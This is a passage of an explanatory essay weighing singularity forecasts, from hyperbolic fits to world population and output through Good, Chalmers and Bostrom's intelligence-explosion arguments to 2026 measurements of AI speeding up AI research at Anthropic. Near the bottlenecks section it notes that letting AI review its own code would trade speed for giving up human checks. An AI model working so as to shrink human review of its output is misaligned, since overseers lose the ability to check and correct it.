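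The feedback might continue in another form. Sandberg describes an argument by Francis Heylighen, who compares the change to the difference between species with many short-lived offspring and species with a few long-lived ones. Better-educated people might improve technology faster even if their numbers stop growing. If so, economic output would now be a better quantity to track than population.

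### Longer records, later dates

The economist Michael Kremer modeled the loop of people, ideas and food in 1993. He assumed that output per person stays at subsistence level and that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. Population then follows the hyperbolic law with exponent 2.

Kremer also tested the idea on population estimates that go back a million years. The test asks whether the growth rate between one estimate and the next depends on the size of the population:

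growth rate = s × N^B

Growth is exponential if B is zero and singular if B is above zero. Using data up to 1960, Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.112, so when the population doubled, its growth rate was about 2.3 times as high. Roodman considers this the only earlier work in the field to use proper econometrics. The estimate is far above zero, but its standard error is meaningful only if the ancient population figures are reliable, and the data stop just before fertility began to fall.

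Johansen and Sornette used data up to 1998, including world output and share prices, and concluded that all of it pointed to a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. But when they fitted a simple curve to population alone and let the date vary freely, they got 2078. The same procedure gave 2068 for the Dow Jones index and 2067 for the S&P. They admit that such fits barely pin down the date, so they added oscillations that speed up as the singularity approaches. These make the curve more flexible, which means it can fit noise as well as the real trend.

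Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had peaked around 1970. They treated this as a rounding-off before the singularity and suggested that humanity had already entered the transition. That is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because both accelerating and slowing growth can then be counted as support.

Roodman's model is more careful. It covers gross world product, the value of everything the world produces, from 10,000 BCE to 2019, and includes random shocks that affect all later growth. For instance, an epidemic might delay the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. In one set of twenty simulated histories, one economy explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. Starting from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047,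 with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

By this model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. That figure is not credible for the world economy, because it reflects random shocks and errors in estimating the parameters but not the possibility that the model is wrong.

Roodman provides evidence that the model is wrong in at least one respect. He fitted it to the data before each observation and checked how well it predicted that observation. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of simulations, while the four observations since 1990 were all low compared with the simulations. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed.

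Growth since David Roodman's model was published doesn't support it. On the smooth curve that reaches infinity in 2047, output grows by almost 70 per cent between 2019 and 2026. At 3 per cent a year, which is close to the usual pace, it grows by 23 per cent. The model includes random shocks, so it allows for a slow stretch, but each slow year pushes the expected date back. A clearer test will come by 2043, because the model gives a 50 per cent chance that the economy will be growing by at least 30 per cent a year by then, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*.

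The best argument for the model is theoretical. If a society doubles its workers, machines and skills, its output should double. If it doubles its technology as well, output quadruples, and the society can invest four times as much next time. Roodman finds that when every input depends on output in this way, steady growth essentially never happens. Economists usually get steady growth by assuming that technology or population grows at a fixed rate. Yet output per person in the United States has grown by a steady 1.7 per cent a year since 1820, while US population growth has fallen to a quarter of its earlier rate. Roodman's theory explains the last ten thousand years better than the last two hundred. He doesn't expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that growth could speed up sharply again, most plausibly through AI, or that the economy could collapse.

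Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, also fitted world output with a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2004. These fits give a wide range of dates.

| Fit | Data | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | population to 1958 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years |
| Hanson's best hyperbola | output to about 2000 | 2004 |
| Johansen and Sornette, simple curve | population to 1998 | 2078 |
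| Johansen and Sornette, main result | population, output and share prices | 2052 ± 10 years |
| Roodman | output to 2019 | 2047 ± 16 years |

With forty more years of population data, the predicted date moved from 2026.87 to 2078, which is 51 years later. The two fits differ in other ways too, but it is a bad sign when a predicted date recedes by more years than have passed. The five fits also share much of their evidence. Hanson used a history of world output by the economist Brad De Long, as did Johansen and Sornette, and De Long derived the early part of it from population estimates. The fits' agreement on the twenty-first century is therefore much weaker evidence than five independent measurements would be.

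### Three eras instead of one curve

Hanson thinks past growth followed a series of exponential curves, one for each era, rather than a hyperbola. A new way of making a living starts small, grows faster than the old economy, and eventually dominates it.

| Era | Doubling time of output | When it becomes dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
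| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This model has an average error of 1.7 per cent, against 10 per cent for the hyperbola. The comparison slightly favours the model, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola has three. Hanson also forecast the twentieth century from data up to 1900. The version in the table predicted 22-fold growth, and a simpler version that adds four exponentials predicted 35-fold growth. Actual growth was 37-fold.

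Nobody has yet observed the 6.3-year doubling time. In Hanson's model the industrial era arrives gradually, and by 2020 it contributes as much as the farming economy. Growth at that point is the average of the two eras' rates, or about 5.5 per cent a year, which doubles output in less than 13 years. The last doubling that Roodman records took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. So the world economy has fallen behind this model too, though by less than behind the hyperbola.

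Hanson forecasts that if growth speeds up as much in the next era as it did in past ones, by a factor of roughly 140 to 250, output will double every one to two weeks or so. The timing is far less clear. If the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as an earlier era did, the next era would begin in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier era is used. Another way of counting gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. These dates are little more than illustrations, because there have been so few past transitions.

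A series of exponential growth eras can also reach infinity in finite time. Roodman, commenting on *Does economic history point toward a singularity?*, notes that an era with a doubling time of days could be followed within days by one with a doubling time of seconds. If eras kept shortening like this forever, their total length would be finite. Hanson finds an infinite series of eras unreasonable and suggests only that there may be one more.

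### What the early data can support

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) argues that the data before modern times are too poor to show hyperbolic growth. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a much older book. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but Garfinkel found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and the speedup could just as well have been a single transition.

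A small error can create or remove the trend. Suppose the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and 600 million in 1600, and consider two estimates for the year 1.

| Population in the year 1 | Doubling time before | Doubling time from then to 1600 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million | about 1,600 years | about 1,600 years |
| 200 million | about 1,770 years | about 1,010 years |

The higher estimate implies steady growth for more than eleven thousand years, as Hanson's farming era would suggest, while the lower one implies that growth sped up considerably, as a hyperbola requires. Historians can't measure the ancient world's population accurately enough to rule out either estimate.

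Paul Christiano accepted much of this in his reply, but didn't think it favoured separate eras. Discarding the bad data removes evidence for both views. Growth has accelerated since 1500, a period with better data, and a single accelerating process needs fewer assumptions than three eras and two jumps. Christiano also suspects that people believe in distinct revolutions partly because of the same historical folklore that Garfinkel distrusts. Roodman agreed that the data are bad and that growth may well have accelerated in episodes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the record a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth, which seems about right.

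Forecasts depend on which account of past growth is right. If growth has accelerated continuously, the present slow growth is either a pause or the end of the pattern. If growth has come in separate eras, as AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains, we should expect slower growth for now and perhaps a sudden jump later. If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, history gives no particular reason to expect another jump.

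Recent data suggest that growth may not lead to a singularity. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double: 1,000 years up to the year 1000, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that took even longer. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, growth falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent after fifty years, and the curve has no singularity.

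### Charts of milestones

Some forecasters use historical turning points instead of population or output. In 1947 the French writer François Meyer proposed a law of acceleration based on four dates: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 and 1750. The gaps between them shrink from roughly 3,950 years to 1,650 and then 650. If each later gap were 40 per cent of the one before, the series would end around 2180, but three gaps are too few to establish anything.

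The astronomer Gerald Hawkins did something similar in 1983 with five changes in how people understood the cosmos. His formula put the next change in 2021 and the end of the series in 2053. Five dates give only four gaps, and many formulas with a few adjustable numbers will fit four gaps while predicting different dates for later changes.

Kurzweil's best-known chart of this kind runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time between milestones against how long ago they happened, on logarithmic axes, and the points fall close to a straight line. Critics objected that he had picked the milestones himself, so he added other people's lists, which gave a similar line.

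Using more lists doesn't solve the problem if everyone remembers recent events in more detail. Suppose a historian picks events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. Each gap is a tenth of the previous one, and if the pattern continues, the gaps shrink to nothing at the present. A historian who chose events in the same way in 1500 would have found a singularity in 1500. Kevin Kelly objected that Kurzweil's chart measures time backwards from the present, so it will seem to peak at whatever date someone draws it.

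*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) fitted hyperbolas to two such lists, with events ranging from the origin of the Milky Way to the emergence of democracy. One curve becomes infinite in 2029 and the other in 2027, both suspiciously close to the time of writing. On the first curve, turning points of this importance should now be arriving about once a year. Bellina and colleagues warn against using their fits for long-term prediction, because the step-by-step version of their model never becomes infinite at a finite date.

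The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled many of the lists, preferred an S-curve. In 2002 he concluded that the rate of change had already reached its maximum and would decline. The same milestones therefore support either a coming explosion or a slowdown, depending on which curve one fits to them. Modis's forecast depends on the choice of events as much as Kurzweil's.

### Is the economy speeding up now?

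A forecaster can also look for early signs of a singularity in current economic data. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a model in which computers and software gradually replace labour. If they can replace it easily enough, growth keeps accelerating, though output stays finite at every date. Nordhaus counted growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity. In one simulation, with computing capital improving by 10 per cent a year, growth rose past the top of the chart after about 70 years.

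The model implies several things that statisticians can measure. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, summarizes six tests:

| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows faster | Its growth was slowing |
| Nearly all income goes to owners of capital | Their share was rising by about 0.5 points a year, so this would take about a century |
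| Capital goods become very cheap | Prices were falling slowly, except for computers |
| The capital stock grows faster than output | It was shrinking slightly relative to output |
| Information technology makes up most capital | Its share was rising, but this would take more than a century |
| Wages grow faster | Their growth was slowing |

In the model, workers' wages rise greatly even as their share of income falls towards zero, because total income grows much faster than that share shrinks.

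Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. His tests are better evidence than a fitted date because each follows from a mechanism and could have given the opposite result. But they used data from before the rise of large language models, and projecting a slow trend for a century assumes nothing will speed it up.

The newer figures are a little more encouraging for believers. US labour productivity grew by 2.3 per cent a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6 per cent a year after that (ITIF, *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?*, 2025). *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, February 2026) reports an expert's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 as companies began to benefit from earlier investments in AI. Doubling 1.6 per cent gives 3.2 per cent, which is good, but it would have to double almost three more times to reach 20 per cent, and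 one strong year may be a fluctuation.

Modest growth now doesn't rule out rapid growth in a few years. Suppose the automated part of the economy doubles every year. When it makes up 1 per cent of the total, it adds about one percentage point to growth, which is easy to miss. A little over three years later, it makes up about 10 per cent and adds about ten points. National statistics would therefore give only a few years' warning. They can show that an economic singularity hasn't started, but they are much weaker evidence that one won't start in the 2030s.

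### How to check a date

Four checks will deal with most dates drawn from historical data:

- Trace the data to their source. Several charts that use the same old population estimates count as roughly one piece of evidence, and milestones that the forecaster chose count for less.
- Try rival curves, such as an S-curve or a few exponentials joined together. If they fit about as well and give no date, the date comes from the choice of curve.
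- Ask what the error bars include. They usually assume that the curve is right and the data are sound. Leaving out the last few decades and fitting the curve again will show how stable the date is.
- Look at what has happened since publication, starting with the growth rate. If the forecaster has issued a new date, check whether it is further away than the old one was.

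## Would self-improving AI grow fast enough?

A curve fitted to past population or output can give a date for a singularity, but it doesn't explain why growth would speed up again. Self-improving AI would provide a reason. Few people now doubt that AI can help build better AI. The disagreement is about how much each improvement helps with the next.

### The argument from Good to Chalmers

Good's 1965 argument fits in three lines:

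1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an intelligence explosion would follow.

The premises imply that the machine would be a better designer than any person, but they don't establish how far its designs would improve on the machine itself. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale and designs one that scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before. The next scores are 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 120, so there is no explosion.

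Chalmers filled this gap in 2010 with what he called the proportionality thesis. As Thorstad presents it, his argument comes to this:

1. People build a machine more intelligent than themselves.
2. A gain in intelligence always brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligence.
3. Each machine uses that ability to build a successor, and the rounds don't take too long.
4. So each machine is at least as big an improvement as the last, and machines soon leave people far behind.

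The growth claim depends on premise 2. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, a hundredfold gain takes about 48 rounds of improvement. That is 24 years at two rounds a year, or less than one year at a round a week. But if each percentage gain is only nine-tenths of the previous one (10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on), intelligence never reaches 2.7 times its starting level, however many rounds there are.

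Chalmers gave one example in support. He thought the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that a single example from the early history of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, can't support a thesis about what always happens. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but worse at designing computers.

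Chalmers can avoid the last problem by talking only about design ability, not intelligence. But then the example supports the proportionality thesis only if Turing's machines were themselves good at design, and the first computers could hardly design anything. The thesis therefore needs better evidence, and the obvious source is the record of how much research it takes to improve a technology.

### Bostrom's eighteen months

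The philosopher Nick Bostrom put numbers on the claim in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his model, the speed at which a machine's intelligence, I, grows depends on the design effort that goes into it, which he calls optimization power, and on the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence, which he calls recalcitrance:

dI/dt = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Thorstad's account of the model, the first doubling takes 7.5 months. By month 17.9 intelligence has risen a thousandfold, and at month 18 it becomes infinite.

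These figures follow if recalcitrance equals 1/I, people contribute a constant effort, and the machine adds effort proportional to I that initially equals theirs. People working alone would then take all 18 months to double the machine's intelligence. With the machine's help, intelligence reaches nearly four times its starting level after a year and about 25 times after 17 months, so almost all the growth happens in the final month. Bostrom thought it highly likely that the real transition would take between minutes and a few years.

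The result depends mostly on recalcitrance. Once the machine does nearly all the design work, the possibilities are:

| How recalcitrance changes | Speed of growth | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | proportional to I² | infinite at a finite date |
| Stays constant | proportional to I | exponential growth |
| Rises in proportion to I | constant | linear growth |

Bostrom offers several reasons to expect low recalcitrance, such as that engineers could quickly simplify the first working emulation of a human brain, or that a machine could read the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts that these things might happen but sees no reason to think they would lead to superintelligence. Humanity already has the Library of Congress, and the benefit has been limited. Other suggestions, such as that a single clever insight could produce superintelligence at once, seem to him to restate the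 hope for rapid growth without giving a reason to expect it.

Bostrom's argument that recalcitrance falls as 1/I relies on the history of computing. He supposes that computer systems doubled in capacity every 18 months while the effort put into them stayed roughly constant. Exponential growth from constant effort would mean that each added unit of capacity took less effort than the last. But Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant. He cites work by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept up with Moore's law only because companies put far more people and money into research.

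Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, but this depends on whether effort is measured per doubling or per transistor. Doubling chip capacity took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. At one doubling every two years, however, a doubling at the end of that period added about 3 million times as many transistors as one at the beginning, so the effort for each added transistor fell by a factor of about 165,000. Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, and on that definition it fell almost as fast as his model requires.

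Thorstad's conclusion holds if each doubling of chip capacity adds the same amount of intelligence, as his evidence from chess and weather forecasting suggests. In that case, the research effort needed for each step in intelligence grew 18-fold. So the data on chips can't settle the dispute unless we also know how intelligence relates to computing power, and whether the effort that machines put into research grows with their intelligence or only with their number.

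### When falling research productivity allows an explosion

The increasing difficulty of research is probably the best known of Thorstad's five objections. He compares it to fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first. The number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields slowed by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

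It doesn't follow that growth must slow, because a self-improving system also gains researchers. Ord shows how to weigh these effects with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If L stays fixed, the percentage growth rate of A keeps falling.

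Now let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, C. If AI does all the research, and does it as well as people, the number of researchers is L = C × A. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the power law dA/dt = k × A^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates towards infinity if r is above 1, which requires the gain from extra researchers (λ) to exceed the rate at which ideas get harder to find (β). Equivalently, the returns to research, λ/β, must be above 1, so that output more than doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

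Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and computing power stays constant:

| λ | β | Research returns | Tenth doubling takes | All ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 42 months | 20 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three rows, but growth accelerates in the first, stays exponential in the second and slows in the third. Missing the threshold rules out an explosion, but software can still improve a great deal. Even in the third row, it becomes a thousand times as efficient in twenty years.

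The chip data allow a rough estimate of research returns for one technology. Capacity doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first figure by the second gives research returns of about 5, far above the threshold. Chips, Thorstad's best-known example of falling productivity, would therefore have improved explosively if faster chips had automatically supplied all the research effort. Faster chips didn't supply all of it because chip research also needs laboratories, factories and a lot of money, and making each generation of chips takes time.

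A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper made a similar point, citing work by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. Standard growth models predict hyperbolic growth even when returns to innovation diminish strongly, provided that AI can do most kinds of work and economic output can pay for more AI workers. Someone replied, fairly, that Thorstad never treated diminishing returns as decisive, but listed them as one reason for doubt and then asked for a strong argument on the other side. Jones's equation makes that request more precise, since a defender has to show that λ exceeds β for AI research and will continue to.

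Ord notes that Tom Davidson and colleagues used this kind of model in 2026, and that Davidson and Tom Houlden had earlier built a version in which AI gradually takes over from human researchers. Measuring efficiency avoids having to measure intelligence, and it means the model describes a labour explosion, in which the same computers do the work of more and more researchers who are no cleverer than before. Ord regards this as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent, but he says nobody has properly modelled that part.

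A labour explosion avoids another of Thorstad's objections, that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. If software becomes ten times as efficient, the same chips can run ten times as many AI researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent. We can't tell from the equation whether a very large number of such researchers could produce something far more intelligent than themselves.

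### What AI already does in AI research

Until recently, people argued about AI self-improvement without direct evidence. By 2026, AI was doing a substantial part of the research at the leading companies, and Anthropic had published several measurements of this work.

One of these is the amount of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, the figure still implies that AI coding tools more than double what a researcher gets done. In a simple model of this kind, output is proportional to code^s, where s is coding's share of the work, and other work stays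 the same. Eight times as much code then doubles output if s is a third, but raises it by only half if s is a fifth. The extra code also has to be as useful as the old code. Other METR researchers found in March that maintainers of software projects would reject about half of the AI contributions that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

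The increase is striking, but Claude's share of the work doesn't measure how much faster research has become. Suppose Claude took over 26 per cent of what people used to do and finished it instantly, while everything else went at the old pace. Research would take 74 per cent as long, so it would be 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be much larger if Claude also helped people with the other 74 per cent, or close to zero if Claude's projects were mostly ones that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

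The same formula shows why the last part of automation matters most. Research becomes twice as fast when AI instantly does 50 per cent of it, ten times as fast at 90 per cent and a hundred times as fast at 99 per cent. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). But a few months of data can't show whether the last tenth will be as easy to automate as the first quarter.

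Choosing what to work on may be one of the harder parts of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choices held up against the human researcher's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026. AI seems to be improving at research judgement as well as coding, at least over single steps. Designing a whole study is harder. In November, models designed tests for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.

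### METR's visit to Anthropic

Speed is what matters for an explosion, and the best evidence on it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had improved its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion:

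| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone would make it about 1.7 times as fast. Under the estimate that includes all developers, AI alone would make it only 1.3 times as fast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

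More computing power is the most obvious rival explanation. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in ability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, suggested that the company might have used more computing power than usual, in which case progress could slow again. METR, which had access to the internal figures, is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the acceleration.

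Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*), so investors were watching its rate of progress. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, though, and had criticised Anthropic before. In May it reviewed an earlier risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, a problem METR had seen in its own research.

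Anthropic's estimates were lower until recently. In August the company said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By early November it was telling prospective shareholders that it might soon reach its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of the overall pace because of AI. Ajeya Cotra, who did not work on METR's assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already reached that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026).

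### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Cotra also asks how much AI must be helping individual researchers if the overall pace of AI progress has doubled. Progress comes from more training computation and better software, and AI researchers mainly speed up the software. Suppose each source contributed one unit of progress a year. If computation still contributes one unit, doubling the total from two to four requires three from software, so software has to improve three times as fast.

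Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so that the speed of software progress is proportional to

√(labour × experiments)

If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, tripling the speed of software progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for somewhat smaller effects and gets a range of about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra's rough final figure is ten times. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

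A tenfold speed-up here means that each researcher in effect does ten days of work each day. This is much better than having ten times as many colleagues, who would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of one another's work. When Anthropic suggested a smaller, fourfold gain of this type, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely. METR's findings make such a gain more plausible, but Cotra inferred the tenfold figure from a simple model, and the staff estimates that agree with it are the kind of evidence METR distrusts.

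If the model is right, further acceleration takes more and more resources. The table continues the calculation from equal starting contributions and doesn't account for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Overall pace of progress | Pace of software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 8 times | 15 times | 225 times |

Believers can point to the table's roughly tenfold increase in research labour within about a year, most of it apparently supplied by AI, and to the fact that software can be copied. Sceptics can reply that this increase only doubled the pace, as one would expect if something other than labour limits research.

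### Do bottlenecks stop the loop?

Thorstad's third objection concerns such limits. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instant and the remaining tenth can't be sped up, the whole process gets only ten times faster. New hardware, for instance, requires mines, factories and power supplies, and a delay in any one of them holds up the rest. Thorstad doesn't think they could all become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

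In the discussion under Harris's summary, one commenter replied that inputs to AI research can partly replace one another. If data runs short, researchers can look for algorithms that need less of it or use computing power to generate more. Another thought the objection would also rule out superhuman chess programs, which already exist despite bottlenecks. This second reply is weaker, because a chess program can play millions of games against itself without waiting for anything outside the computer, while AI researchers have to wait for large and expensive experiments.

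How much this matters depends on how far clever researchers can make up for a lack of experiments. There are three simple cases:

- If they can't make up for it at all, progress can go no faster than the supply of computing power for experiments allows, and extra AI researchers add nothing once they have used it up.
- Under Cotra's square-root rule, extra labour always helps, but only half as strongly as when experiments grow along with it. With a fixed supply of computing power, the condition for an explosion becomes λ/2 > β, so research returns have to be above 2.
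- If more efficient software makes experiments cheaper at the same rate as it makes AI labour cheaper, the supply of experiments grows with the supply of labour, and the threshold goes back to 1.

The last case is plausible for small experiments. It is less plausible for tests at the scale of the largest models, because developers use efficiency gains to train bigger models as well as cheaper ones.

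Estimates of research returns for AI software have the same problem. As an invented example, suppose that, before AI contributed much, software became three times as efficient each year while the number of researchers doubled and computing power for experiments grew fourfold. The estimated return is about 1.6 if only researchers are counted, about 1.06 if labour and experiments get equal weight, and about 0.8 if only experiments are counted. The same record can therefore suggest an explosion or no explosion, depending on what one counts as research.

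METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This weakens Thorstad's objection for the near future, though Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis of bottlenecks. According to The Decoder, people at Anthropic now struggle to review all the code that AI writes, which is a new bottleneck. The company could remove it by letting AI review the code, but then the speed-up would come partly from giving up human checks.

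Thorstad is concerned with growth over many orders of magnitude, where a small loss in each round adds up. He never claimed that bottlenecks or harder ideas would stop the next few steps, and a year of fast progress at one company provides little evidence about growth on the larger scale. His fourth objection, that energy, materials and the laws of physics limit growth, also applies mostly to the later stages, so the recent figures are barely relevant to it.

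### Faster progress or accelerating progress?

Thorstad's remaining objection is that the singularity hypothesis is an extraordinary claim, so we should think it unlikely until someone provides extraordinary evidence. Dan Williams, a philosopher, sympathises with this view but notes that in a 2022 tournament, experienced forecasters with good track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, concludes that sceptics have reason to expect slower and more uneven change than believers do, but that the best sceptical arguments aren't objections to the direction of change.

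Forecasts of AI's effect on research have also been too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Events have therefore weakened the presumption that nothing unusual is happening. But most of Thorstad's paper is about a particular growth law, and doubting that law is different from doubting a forecast because it sounds strange.

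A participant in the discussion of Harris's summary distinguished accelerated growth, which has moved to a higher rate, from accelerating growth, whose rate keeps rising. The singularity hypothesis requires accelerating growth. METR's main estimate compares the average pace since October 2025 with the average pace before it. A one-time doubling of the pace would produce that result, and so would the first year of a continuing speed-up.

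Suppose progress in each of five years is measured in units of the old yearly pace:

| Year | One step up | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 32 |
| Total | 10 | 62 |

The two paths are the same in the first year, and the evidence ends at roughly that point. METR judges that AI's share of the acceleration has grown since late 2025. That would fit either a loop that is getting stronger or a constant pace in which AI has replaced some temporary cause.

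Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation would then give superintelligence within a year. That is much sooner than most outside researchers have projected, including Daniel Kokotajlo's *AI 2027* team. Mowshowitz puts current progress several months ahead of that team's scenario. The extrapolation assumes that each gain in AI ability keeps adding enough research to produce the next gain. This is a version of Chalmers's premise 2 that companies can measure.

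METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which is one reason for caution. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica points out that it may not carry over to more complex real-world work. If AI improves twice as fast at tasks with clear answers but more slowly at choosing research questions and judging results, progress on benchmarks could keep accelerating while the self-improvement loop weakens.

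Ord points out that even a one-time speed-up could bring many of the same dangers as an explosion if it were large enough. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old human pace. Only measurements over several more years can distinguish such a speed-up from the self-feeding growth that Good and Chalmers described. If Anthropic's pace is still about double the old one at the end of 2027, despite much more AI labour, that would be strong evidence against self-feeding growth. If the pace has doubled again without faster growth in computing power, self-feeding growth would be much harder to doubt, at least over that range.

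## What limits do to a singularity claim

AI that improves itself still needs matter, energy and time, and the supply of each is finite. Thorstad counts this among his objections to the singularity. These limits would eventually stop growth, but whether they rule out a singularity depends on how far away they are and on what is supposed to happen before growth reaches them.

### How far away the physical limits are

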